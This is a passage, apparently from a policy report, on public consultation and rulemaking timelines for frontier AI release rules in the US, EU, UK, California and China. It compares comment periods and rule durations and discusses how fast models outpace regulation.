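|---|---|---|
| A question about review periods of 14, 30 or 60 days | 30 days | No, because commenters knew it was an option |
| Rules for all models, with a question about whether to leave out open weights | Rules for closed models only | Probably not. A court let railway regulators adopt part of a proposal after they had asked a similar question |
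| A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with a question about whether it is low enough | A threshold of 10²⁵ | Uncertain, as with the lead limit |
| Rules for public release, with no mention of internal use | Rules for internal use as well | Almost certainly. As one court put it, "something is not a logical outgrowth of nothing" |

In the last case, the department could not defend itself by saying that several commenters had asked for rules on internal use. Courts have held that notice must come from the agency, because nobody can be expected to read every other comment and guess which ones the agency will accept. The department would have to publish a supplemental notice and take comments again. The Federal Aviation Administration did this when commenters told it that its "clarification" of a drug-testing rule was really a costly change. The extra round delayed the rule but helped the agency win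 when companies sued.

An agency can avoid many second rounds of consultation by listing specific alternatives at the start. This is especially useful for AI, because the best threshold or test may change while the agency is reading the comments. Saying only that "other approaches" are possible would not be enough, since people can't comment usefully on options they have to guess.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

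The European Commission consults mostly before a legal text exists. It usually starts with a call for evidence, which describes a problem and asks whether the EU should act. One call on corporate tax, open for a month in early 2026, asked about administrative costs, outdated or overlapping rules and unclear provisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU plans sweeping reform of cross-border tax laws by June* (2026). For major proposals, the Commission adds a longer public consultation, normally with a questionnaire. In its current revision of EU product law, it promised a factual summary eight weeks after the consultation closed and a later report on how the answers shaped the proposal, according to LexisNexis' *Commission launches consultation on New Legislative Framework revision*.

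The European Parliament and the member states then amend the proposal, often heavily. The final law may cover something that was not in the Commission's questionnaire, and the American test for whether a second round of consultation is needed does not apply.

Much of the detail of the AI Act's rules for frontier models is in the voluntary Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it in successive drafts, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. Participants could therefore criticise specific wording and see whether it changed in the next draft. Developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. Developers had good reason to be consulted, since they would have to carry out the commitments, but the workshops also gave them a chance to weaken those commitments without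 others being able to reply.

The Commission asks outside standards organisations to write technical standards, and much of that work happens in committees that few members of the public follow. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that these organisations work more openly, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

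The Commission can also shorten or skip its usual steps when it considers a proposal urgent, as it might with a dangerous new AI model. The Ombudswoman found maladministration in three urgent cases, on corporate sustainability rules, farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making* reports that the Commission had failed to justify the urgency properly to the public or to record why it departed from its own rules. The Ombudswoman can recommend changes but can't annul a law, so skipping a consultation is less of a legal risk in the EU than in the United States.

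In April 2026 the Commission presented a reform that further defines urgency. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of environmental groups, objected in *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* (2026) that the criteria included a vague "political context". Legal scholars writing on Verfassungsblog (2026) warned that the reform could turn consultation from a duty into a choice. The Commission replied in August that exceptions would be strictly limited and documented, and that targeted consultations would complement public ones, according to the EEB's *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* (2026). The Commission is still revising the detailed guidelines, so it is not yet clear whether the critics are right.

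The United Kingdom relies on about a page of advice to officials. The government's *Consultation Principles 2018* (2018) asks departments to consult while a policy is still being formed and to give enough information for an informed answer. Departments should set the consultation's length in proportion to the proposal and publish a response within 12 weeks or explain the delay. They also shouldn't ask about questions they have already decided. For example, a department that had settled on a 30-day review could ask how to run it but shouldn't present its length as undecided.

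The principles have no legal force, but British courts have developed similar requirements and can quash a decision if the department consulted unfairly, even if the consultation was voluntary. The courts ask whether the department consulted while its proposals were still at a formative stage, gave people enough information and time to respond, and conscientiously considered the answers.

### Questions for a release rule

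A consultation on the imagined rule would have to cover at least eight questions, and the people who know most about each one usually have something to gain from the answer.

| Question | Who has the knowledge | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage.** Should training compute, spending or tested ability bring a model under the rule, and at what level? | Developers know their computing and costs. Outside evaluators know which smaller models are dangerous. | Large developers gain from a test that also burdens smaller rivals, and small developers from a high threshold. Evaluators get more work from a low one. |
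| **Evidence.** Which tests count, and what result justifies holding a model back? | Developers, evaluators, and government experts on hacking and weapons | Developers prefer tests they already run, and evaluators prefer tests they sell. Officials want a standard that protects them from blame. |
| **Review period.** Should it last 14, 30 or 60 days, and when does it start? | Reviewers know how long tests take. Developers know what a delay costs. Operators of hospitals or power grids know how long repairs take. | Developers want a short period and reviewers a long one. Operators want more time if they have early access to the model. |
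| **Default.** If the regulator is late, may the developer go ahead? | Officials who plan budgets and staffing know whether the deadline is realistic. | Developers want permission to release. A regulator is under less pressure if the model has to wait. |
| **Open weights.** Do they need a stricter test or a longer wait? | Security researchers know how easily people remove safeguards. Hospitals, universities and start-ups know what they use open models for. | Companies that sell access to closed models gain if free competitors face stricter rules. Open-model developers want an exemption. |
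| **Early access.** Who may use a model before the public, and who chooses? | Defenders of important systems, including those whom nobody has invited so far | Current partners gain from a short list, and excluded organisations from public criteria. |
| **Confidentiality.** What must developers hand over, and what may the regulator publish? | Developers know their trade secrets, and security agencies know what would help an attacker. | Developers and officials can both use secrecy to hide mistakes. Journalists and researchers want more disclosure. |
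| **Appeal.** Who may challenge a decision, where and how quickly? | Lawyers, judges, and companies that have received such orders | Developers want to challenge refusals, and public-interest groups want to challenge approvals. |

The row on early access shows what officials may miss if they consult only developers. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that under the secret framework the administration could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. He offers this as a hypothetical, and nothing suggests it has happened. Political parties and election lawyers would have raised the problem at once, but an AI company discussing the framework in private has little reason to.

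Asking developers for facts works better than asking for their preferences, because the department can check facts. To set the review period, it could ask when their last five models finished training, finished testing and went on sale. Suppose a model finished training on 1 March, and the company planned to finish its own tests on 10 April and release the model on 15 April. A 30-day review that started on 1 March would end before the company's tests did and would not delay the release. A review that started on 10 April would end on 10 May and delay the release by 25 days. A developer that answered only "30 days is too long" would leave out the more important question of when the period starts.

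Facts alone can't settle some questions. The right default, for example, depends partly on how much risk people should accept. A developer can report what a delay costs, but it has no special authority on how much risk is acceptable.

### Evidence that the public cannot see

A consultation lets outsiders check the government's reasoning. For release rules, some of that reasoning could help an attacker, and some includes companies' proprietary information. A regulator can't publish working attacks on bank software to justify its cyber threshold, or a developer's training methods, which competitors would copy.

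This is also a legal problem in the US. In a 2023 case about pipeline safety, a court held that an agency must disclose the critical information behind a proposal in time for comment. The regulator had published a risk assessment that covered long-distance pipelines but not the smaller ones that collect gas from wells, yet it applied the final rule to both. If the Commerce Department justified its threshold only with classified tests, developers could argue that they had even less to comment on than commenters in the pipeline case.

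Executive Order 14409 already created this situation for the voluntary framework. The newsletter hightechir, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, notes that when the benchmark is classified, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by engaging with the government. The department could try to use the exception for military and foreign affairs to avoid the duty to disclose, but it would then give up the consultation and still not know whether outsiders thought its threshold made sense.

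However, most of what people need to comment is not dangerous. OpenAI, for example, published its definition of a Critical cyber capability and its test results for GPT-6 Astra without publishing the attacks. A regulator could describe the kind of ability it is worried about and publish retired test questions, the scoring method and the overall results, while keeping current questions and working attacks secret. To protect trade secrets, agencies commonly ask a company for a full version of its submission and a public one with the sensitive parts removed. The department should make the company justify each removal, or companies will remove too much.

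Some details need to be discussed in closed technical sessions. The main risk is that the participants shape the rule and nobody else can answer their arguments, as happened when officials showed the August framework to large companies. To reduce this risk, the department could invite open-model developers and academic researchers as well as the largest companies. It could also publish the list of participants and a summary of their arguments early enough for others to respond during the comment period.

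For classified evidence, a small group of reviewers with security clearances could read everything and report publicly on whether it supports the proposed threshold. The public would have to trust their judgement, but that is better than trusting the department alone. The government decides who gets a clearance, so it could favour reviewers who are likely to agree with it. Letting Congress's auditors choose the reviewers would reduce this risk. Reviewers should also be free to disagree publicly without revealing the classified evidence, for example by saying "the tests do not justify the chosen level".

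### Whose comments change rules?

The right to comment is more useful to people who have staff to write comments. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and compared this with how the final rule differed from the proposal. Rules tended to move in the direction business commenters wanted, and more so when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters, while other groups had no comparable influence.

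Much of the contact between an agency and outside groups happens before there is a proposal to comment on. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. Before a proposal was published, industry had an average of 84 recorded informal contacts with the EPA per rule, while public-interest groups had fewer than one. Industry also sent most of the formal comments.

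These studies can't show that the changes companies won were unjustified. Businesses may have more influence because they know more about how a rule will work, and an agency should correct a real mistake when a company points it out. Comparing proposals with final rules also misses influence on the proposal itself, and rules that an agency never proposed because it expected opposition. Neither study is about AI, and the pattern may differ where companies disagree with each other, as developers of open and closed models do.

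Still, the conditions behind the pattern are stronger for frontier AI. Few people outside the developers understand these models well, and many of those people work for the companies, take their money or depend on them for access. A regulator could ask commenters to disclose such ties, and it could pay independent evaluators and academics for detailed comments. It could also give small organisations more time to respond. The British principles note that charities may need longer than businesses.

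Many of the people affected live abroad. A US rule can determine when a European bank gets a tool for repairing its software, and whether attackers in other countries get it first. Foreigners may comment on US proposals, but their interests carry little political weight there. American officials still have a selfish reason to listen to them. War on the Rocks warns that unpredictable pauses in access to American models push foreign governments and businesses towards Chinese ones. Foreign governments also need to know whether they can examine a model themselves before release, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the matters the secret framework leaves unclear.

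An agency can also receive too many comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million on its plan to repeal internet rules known as net neutrality. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, many submitted in the names of real people without their consent. Most of the campaigns behind them used copied or lightly varied text, which software can group, but a language model can now write a million comments that all look different.

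Mass and machine-written comments matter less than they might seem to, because an agency has to consider arguments rather than count votes. A good argument carries the same weight whether one person or a million people make it, and whether or not a machine helped to write it. The main problem is the staff time needed to read the comments. If each takes ten minutes, 20,000 comments take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of work for one person. Software could group comments by argument, and staff could check the sorting by reading samples from every group. Asking for evidence on specific questions would also help, because a fake commenter will struggle to supply details such as a hospital's actual repair times. Using false names is a separate offence against the people impersonated. A regulator could confirm identities by email while still accepting anonymous submissions from employees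 who fear retaliation.

### Citizen panels and negotiated rules

A citizen panel reaches people who would not send in a written comment. Organisers choose the members by lottery to match the population in age, region and education. The members hear from and question experts who disagree with each other, and then make recommendations. Ireland used this method before its 2018 referendum on abortion, with an assembly of 99 citizens chaired by a judge.

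For release rules, a panel could judge how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one, though it would be a poor judge of whether a test measures hacking ability. The first judgement determines how strong the evidence of danger must be to justify a delay. Experts can estimate the chance that a model is dangerous, but they have no better claim than anyone else to weigh the two mistakes. The choice of experts and examples can easily steer the result, so the organisers would need to let critics check the briefing material. Even then, the regulator should treat the panel's answer as advice, because its members are not accountable to voters.

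Negotiated rulemaking is meant for the people with the largest stakes. A 1990 US law lets an agency set up a committee, normally of at most 25 people, to represent the interests a rule would significantly affect. The members try to agree on a text, which the agency then usually publishes as its proposal for public comment. Frontier AI seems suited to this in one way, because there are few leading developers and each could send someone with technical knowledge. A committee might agree fairly easily on what a complete file contains or how a developer should hand over a model securely.

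It would be less suitable for deciding which models are too dangerous. Agreement normally has to be unanimous, so a single developer could block a strict threshold. The people a catastrophe would harm are so numerous and scattered that they have no obvious representative. The law also generally requires open meetings, which would make it hard to discuss secret tests.

Negotiated rulemaking has a modest record elsewhere too. In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese found that the EPA's negotiated rules took about as long as its other rules, and that opponents challenged them in court at least as often. Agencies choose which rules to negotiate, so some of those rules might have gone worse without negotiation. Still, his findings are a reason to use a committee for the technical procedures, where developers know most, and to leave the danger threshold to an open consultation.

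## How long have such processes taken?

A consultation on release rules might take 30 days or more than five years, depending on what people count. Three lengths of time often get mixed up:

- The comment window is the period in which people can send in their views.
- The rulemaking runs from the day an agency starts work on a rule to the day it publishes the final text.
- The time to an enforceable duty runs from the first public proposal to the day a company has to comply.

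Public consultation can be a small part of the time it takes to regulate AI. The European Commission took comments on its proposal for the EU's AI Act for 102 days in 2021, and the EU adopted the law about three years after the proposal. Developers of general-purpose models had no duties under it until August 2025, more than four years after the proposal, and the Commission could not fine them until a year after that.

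### The comment window

In the United States, Executive Order 12866, which has governed White House review of regulations since 1993, calls for a public comment period of at least 60 days in most cases. The Office of the Federal Register says agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days but may allow 180 days or more for complex rules. The Commerce Department allowed 30 days in each of its two consultations on frontier models in 2024.

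The European Commission's guidelines allow four weeks for a call for evidence and 12 weeks for a public consultation. After the Commission adopts a legislative proposal, people normally have another eight weeks to comment, so a major law can be open for comment for 24 weeks in all. People have four weeks to comment on draft implementing rules. The Commission is revising these guidelines, so the periods may change.

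The United Kingdom has moved away from fixed consultation periods. A 2008 code of practice set a minimum of 12 weeks for departments' consultations. The government replaced that minimum in 2012 with a range of two to 12 weeks, and the current principles, from 2018, specify no length.

### Whole rulemakings

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 major or otherwise significant rules for its report *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). It picked them at random from those that four agencies had completed between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took just over four years on average from start to finish. The fastest took about a year and the slowest nearly 14.

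On average, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, took just over one year per rule, the Department of Transportation just over three, the EPA five and a half, and the FDA seven. These figures are rough because they cover only four rules from each agency, and GAO warns that its sample does not represent all agencies or all rules. Two very slow FDA rules, on dietary supplements and on drug labels for doctors, also raise the overall mean. Half of the 16 rules took about three years or less.

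For most of the rules, the agency spent at least as long preparing the proposal as it did turning the proposal into the final text. The public sees only the later stage. For example, the EPA convened an expert panel and held public meetings before it proposed two rules on drinking water. The panel and meetings, together with the regulatory analyses and travel for a group of seven related rules, cost more than $13 million.

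In GAO's sample, the closest match to a rule on releasing AI models is probably the Transportation Department's rule on human space flight. It dealt with a new and dangerous technology and only a few companies, and it took a little under two years.

Workplace safety rules have been much slower. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports that the standards the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. Experts and OSHA officials blamed additional procedural requirements, changing priorities and strict review by the courts. When OSHA concentrated on one standard, for instance, work on several others slowed.

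Newer counts come mostly from groups that take a side on regulation. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stronger and faster regulation, used more than 20 years of data from the government's regulatory agenda. Its report *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) puts the average for economically significant rules, those with the largest economic effects, at 2.4 years. The average rose to 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015 and 3.8 years for those finished in 2016.

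The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median rulemaking time of only 13 months and describes slow rulemaking as a problem of particular agencies. The agency that runs Medicare typically took just over a year and the EPA's air office two and a half years, while OSHA took an average of ten years for each of the four rules it issued in the period studied.

These numbers differ partly because Public Citizen counted only the rules with the most at stake and used a mean, which a few very slow rules can raise a good deal. The Cato median includes 22 "instantaneous" rules that agencies issued without first proposing them. A rule on frontier models would be novel, technical and expensive for powerful companies, so the figures for economically significant rules are a better guide than the median for ordinary ones. In the United States, it seems reasonable to expect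 two to four years from the start of work to a final rule, and Congress would have to pass the law first.

A 60-day comment window is about 4% of GAO's four-year average, and cutting it to 30 days would save only 2%. Comments take more time than the window itself because officials have to read and answer them, but agencies do much of the work before anyone outside sees a draft.

### Does procedure cause the delay?

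Many US legal scholars think that rulemaking has become "ossified", meaning that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements since the 1970s that agencies take far too long to make rules, or give up. If the scholars are right, a government could regulate AI faster by removing some of these requirements, but doing so would save little time if the delay comes mainly from hard questions and political opposition.

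The Interior Department's record supports part of the claim. Among proposals it later adopted, about 90% of those published between 1950 and 1975 were completed within a year, compared with about 65% of those published from 1976 to 1990. The later group took two years to reach 90%.

But the department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period and still completed nearly 90% of its proposals. Fewer than 1% of its rules took five years or more.

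The slower process also produced better explanations. The average final rule from the department's National Park Service grew from about 850 words to about 4,000. In one 1959 final rule, officials wrote only that they had considered all relevant matters, without naming any. In a 1986 rule on signs and structures in a Washington park, they used nearly 6,000 words to summarise and answer the comments, which made the rule much easier to understand and to challenge.

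Two studies cast doubt on the idea that review procedures cause delay. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong, which found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) used data on all active federal agencies that wrote rules from 1983 to 2006. Agencies seemed able to issue many rules fairly quickly, and procedural requirements may even have sped up some of them, though this effect weakened or reversed for proposals that had long been pending.

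The same researchers later surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies, which face many of the same requirements. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, again report that agencies issue numerous rules. Agency leaders may be biased about their own productivity, but they would also have reason to complain about the requirements if these slowed them down.

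When these studies start counting at an agency's published proposal, they leave out the drafting stage, which was often the longer one in GAO's sample. They also can't count rules that an agency never proposed because it expected a long fight. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* replies that many people with expert knowledge of particular agencies consider ossification a serious problem. Their opinion is some evidence, but they may remember the worst cases best.

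Better records would help to settle the dispute. The four agencies GAO studied could give it little systematic data on how much time and staff each requirement took. Officials at several of them mentioned the complexity of the subject, changing priorities and the number of reviews, but could not say how much time each one added.

The clearest figures are for White House review. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB* counts 449 reviews in 2025 and gives a typical length of about two and a half months. A rule reviewed both as a draft and in final form therefore spends about five months there. But a witness at a Senate hearing said that the review of an OSHA rule could last from a few months to a few years, according to Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*.

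White House review takes time, but it led to changes in 10 of the 12 rules in GAO's sample that required it, and in five of them it changed the rule's text. The changes weren't necessarily improvements. One required dietary supplement makers to keep samples for two years instead of three, which saves the companies money but leaves investigators fewer samples to examine.

Procedure probably adds months to most rules and years to a few. It doesn't explain why the SEC can finish a rule in one year while the FDA needs seven, since both have to take and answer comments.

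### What happened in the AI cases

Governments have already run several consultations on the models discussed here, and the results are more varied than the US averages suggest.

#### The United States

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 led to two consultations. For one, it gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the department, took comments from 26 February to 27 March 2024 and received more than 300. It published its report on 30 July, nine months after the order and four days late. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now, but develop the means to monitor them and act later if necessary. The process created no duties, because the order called only for advice.

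The other consultation was about a binding rule. Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, security and safety tests. The department collected some information through a survey early in 2024 but did not publish a proposed rule until 11 September, 317 days after the order. The rule would have required quarterly reports from companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to do so within six months. It would also have covered the owners of very large computing clusters.

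Comments on the reporting rule closed on 11 October. President Trump revoked Biden's order 101 days later, on his first day in office, and no final rule followed. GAO described in 2009 how agencies hurry to finish rules before a president of the other party takes over. Since 1981, every new president from the other party has asked agencies to delay recent rules for reconsideration. A department that starts a two-year rulemaking in the third year of a president's term therefore runs a considerable risk that the next president will delay or abandon the rule.

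#### The European Union

The European Commission published a white paper on AI on 19 February 2020 and received 1,215 comments by the 14 June deadline. It proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and received about 300 more submissions on the text between 26 April and 6 August.

That proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states were still working on their amendments when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They added rules for such models during the negotiations and reached a deal in December 2023. The 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk came at least two years after the public consultation closed, so nobody could comment on it there.

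The Act took effect on 1 August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The process took about five and a half years from the white paper to the start of the duties for general-purpose models. Comments were open for 218 days, or about 11% of that time.

The Code of Practice, which explains those duties, took much less time. The Commission's AI Office held a consultation from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and received nearly 430 submissions. The independent experts published drafts in November, December and the following March, allowing about two weeks for comments on the first and longer for the others.

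The text changed between drafts. Large-scale discrimination, for example, was at first among the systemic risks that every developer would have to assess, but was later moved to a list of further risks to consider. Campaigners saw the move as a concession to industry and could object to it before the text was final.

The AI Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. It came out on 10 July, 69 days late. Developers that had waited for the final wording had 23 days left to decide whether to sign before the duties began.

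#### California

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of academic experts for advice on rules for frontier models. The group published a draft report on 18 March 2025, took comments until 8 April and issued the final version on 17 June. The report favoured transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and outside assessment.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, after the report, he added requirements to publish safety policies and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

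The binding duty began 15 months after the veto and nearly two years after Wiener introduced the failed bill in February 2024. The debate over that bill surely helped. The law was also quick because it required less. Large developers were already writing safety policies, and the duties could begin without waiting for an agency to write detailed rules.

#### The United Kingdom

The British government published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023. It took comments for 12 weeks, until 21 June, and received more than 400 written responses. It replied on 6 February 2024, about 33 weeks after the consultation closed, although its own principles call for a reply within 12 weeks. The government kept its plan to rely on existing regulators, but it accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose models might eventually need binding duties.

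The UK government that took office in July 2024 promised in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans, to seek suitable legislation for developers of powerful AI models. By September 2026 it had not introduced a bill. The consultation took less than a year, and the delay since then has been a political choice.

#### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It and six other government bodies published the final version on 13 July, and the measures took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft appeared.

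The final text was milder. The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which is close to impossible for a model trained on much of the internet. Providers must instead take effective steps to improve the data's quality. Officials also dropped a requirement to retrain a model within three months to stop it from repeating prohibited content, and exempted models that a company does not offer to the public.

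China could move this fast because its ministries can make such measures under existing laws without a legislative vote, and companies there have little hope of overturning them in court. Officials still corrected unworkable provisions. A short consultation can catch such mistakes because a company can explain them in a page. It is less clear that a short consultation would catch a flaw in a danger threshold, or that critics outside the industry had much influence.

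#### The dates compared

| Process | First formal step | Main comment periods | Result | Duties began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inquiry into open weights | Order, 30 Oct 2023 | 26 Feb to 27 Mar 2024 | Report, 30 Jul 2024 | None |
| US reporting rule | Order, 30 Oct 2023 | 11 Sep to 11 Oct 2024 | No final rule | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | White paper, 19 Feb 2020 | 19 Feb to 14 Jun 2020, 26 Apr to 6 Aug 2021 | Law in force, 1 Aug 2024 | 2 Aug 2025 (fines from 2 Aug 2026) |
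| EU Code of Practice | Consultation, 30 Jul 2024 | 30 Jul to 18 Sep 2024, then on three drafts | Final code, 10 Jul 2025 | Voluntary |
| California | Veto of SB 1047, 29 Sep 2024 | 18 Mar to 8 Apr 2025 | SB 53 signed, 29 Sep 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 |
| United Kingdom | White paper, 29 Mar 2023 | 29 Mar to 21 Jun 2023 | Response, 6 Feb 2024, but no bill | None |
| China | Draft measures, 11 Apr 2023 | 11 Apr to 10 May 2023 | Final measures, 13 Jul 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 |

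The length of the comment window did not determine how long any of these processes took. Neither the American reporting rule nor the British bill appeared, even after comments had closed. The EU's long delay came mostly from negotiations between the Parliament and the member states, on a subject that changed during the talks.

There are only seven cases, and they produced very different things. The obstacles differ for a Chinese ministry writing measures, California's legislature passing a statute, and a US department making an implementing rule. The only American attempt at a binding federal rule on frontier models took more than ten months just to reach the comment stage, even though the president wanted it.

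### Could an agency do it in 90 days?

The AI Kill Switch Act would require much faster rulemaking. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the Homeland Security Secretary 90 days from enactment to make rules on which companies and models the law covers and on what shutdown capability those companies must maintain. The Secretary would have to revisit both sets of rules every year. The department would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. These would be due on day 180, three months after the binding rules on the same subject.

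The bill does not exempt these rules from the usual consultation. Two White House reviews of typical length take about 150 days, and a 30-day comment period brings the total to about 180. That is about double the 90-day limit, and it does not include the time needed to write the proposal or read the comments.

The department could meet the deadline only by shortening every stage or by claiming good cause to skip the comment stage. If it shortened every stage, it could, for example, allow 25 days to write the proposal, 10 for White House review, 30 for comments, 15 to answer them and 10 for the final review. Fifteen days would be far too short to answer 20,000 comments. If it claimed good cause, a court might not accept a deadline alone as sufficient reason.

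Agencies have met deadlines this short, but in easier conditions. In March 2020 Congress gave the Small Business Administration 15 days to write rules for emergency pandemic loans and expressly told it not to wait for comments. The agency released the first rules within a week. Many of the rules that agencies issue without taking comments first respond to emergencies. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking*, a newer report with the same title as the 2009 one, covers 128 major rules issued this way, as interim final or direct final rules, from January 2013 to January 2025. Of these, 55 were about COVID-19, and the other 73 come to about six a year.

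The best example of a fast rule with a real consultation is the EPA's phasedown of hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. A law of 27 December 2020 gave the agency 270 days to set up the system. It published its proposal in May 2021, took comments for about seven weeks, and signed the final rule on 23 September, day 270. Congress had made this possible by writing the schedule of reductions into the law, so the EPA mainly had to decide how to share out the allowances. It did not have to decide how much of the gases was too much, which is the kind of question a rule on releasing AI models would raise.

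The federal agencies met the 60-day limit in Executive Order 14409 too, but they produced a voluntary framework that the public could neither read nor comment on. The 90-day limit in Biden's 2023 order is the closest precedent because it concerned the same companies and much of the same information. The Commerce Department conducted a survey early on but did not complete a general rule.

Deadlines still seem to help. Congress had set time limits for nine of the 58 workplace safety standards that GAO examined, and OSHA finished those in half the usual time on average, a GAO director told the Senate hearing that Littler describes. That is still three and a half years, compared with the usual seven. Some of the difference may be because Congress sets deadlines for rules it cares about and has already thought through.

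Agencies often miss deadlines as well. The Fish and Wildlife Service generally has one year, with some extensions, to decide on a proposal to protect an endangered species. Between 1974 and 1990 it completed a little under 60% of these proposals within a year, compared with almost all of its other rules. The endangered species rules needed more scientific evidence and met more opposition, as a rule on releasing AI models would.

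There is a good precedent for completing a full AI rule with public consultation in nine months, but not in 90 days. In the nine-month case, the legislature had already answered the hardest question itself.

### How far do models move in the meantime?

On 11 September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule, with a threshold based on training compute. The next day, OpenAI released o1, the reasoning model that exposed a weakness in such thresholds. Commenters could still point this out during the 30-day comment period, but they would have been too late if o1 had been released a month after the period closed.

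The pace of releases has not slowed since. In the 168 days between 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, and 17 November, OpenAI alone launched GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Two typical White House reviews and a 30-day comment period would take slightly longer, at 180 days.

Epoch AI finds that a model typically holds the top score for about seven weeks before another overtakes it. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, has doubled about every six and a half months over the whole period since 2019, but about every three months since 2024. The table shows how much would change while an agency made a rule if these rates continued.

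| If this rate continues | During a one-year process | During a two-year process |
|---|---|---|
| A new top model every 7 weeks | About 7 changes at the top | About 15 changes |
| Task length doubles every 6.5 months | 3.6 times as long | 13 times as long |
| Task length doubles every 3 months | 16 times as long | 256 times as long |

For example, suppose the best model can do ten-hour tasks when the agency starts work. After a year, the best model could do 36-hour tasks at the slower rate and 160-hour tasks at the faster one. After two years, the figures would be about 130 hours and 2,560 hours, and the second is more than a year of full-time work for one person.

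These are extrapolations, and the two-year figures deserve little confidence. The gap between 13 times and 256 times comes entirely from the choice of period. If the faster rate held for the four years that an average rule took in GAO's 2009 sample, task length would grow more than 65,000-fold, a projection too uncertain to plan around. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably. A change at the top of a ranking may be tiny. Seven weeks is a median, so the number of changes in a given year could be well above or below seven.

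Still, even the slowest rate in the table is a problem for a rule that contains technical details. At that rate, if an agency took two years to write the rule, models could by the end do tasks 13 times as long as they could at the start. The agency's tests might by then be so easy that every leading model gets the same result, and its estimates of what a developer can do to prevent misuse would be just as old.

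Some parts of a rule go out of date faster than others, though. When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, very few models had used that much computation. By April 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone, the threshold was about to cover tens of models. The same negotiations produced a duty to assess a model's risks and report serious incidents, and that duty makes as much sense for the models of 2026 as it did in 2023.

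## Can rules be made and revised faster without becoming worse?

A government that waits for good evidence about a technology's harms may act too late to control it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, people have built businesses and habits around it, and control has become slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

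Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they can easily correct. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls the same problem in AI an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. A rule on releasing models therefore needs to be quick to write and easy to revise.

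### Principles or detailed rules?

How quickly a rule goes out of date depends partly on how specific it is. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with detailed rules that prescribe a particular test. Detailed rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date faster and encourage box-ticking.

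Here is one release duty written both ways, with an invented test:

- As a principle: "A developer must not release a frontier model unless the remaining risk of severe harm to other people is acceptably low."
- As a detailed rule: "Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer must run version 1 of the National Cyber Test, with ten attempts at each task. It must not release a model that solves more than 20% of the tasks."

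| Change in technology | Principle | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|
| A small model learns hacking skills from a larger one | Still applies, if "frontier" refers to ability | Does not apply, because training took too little computation |
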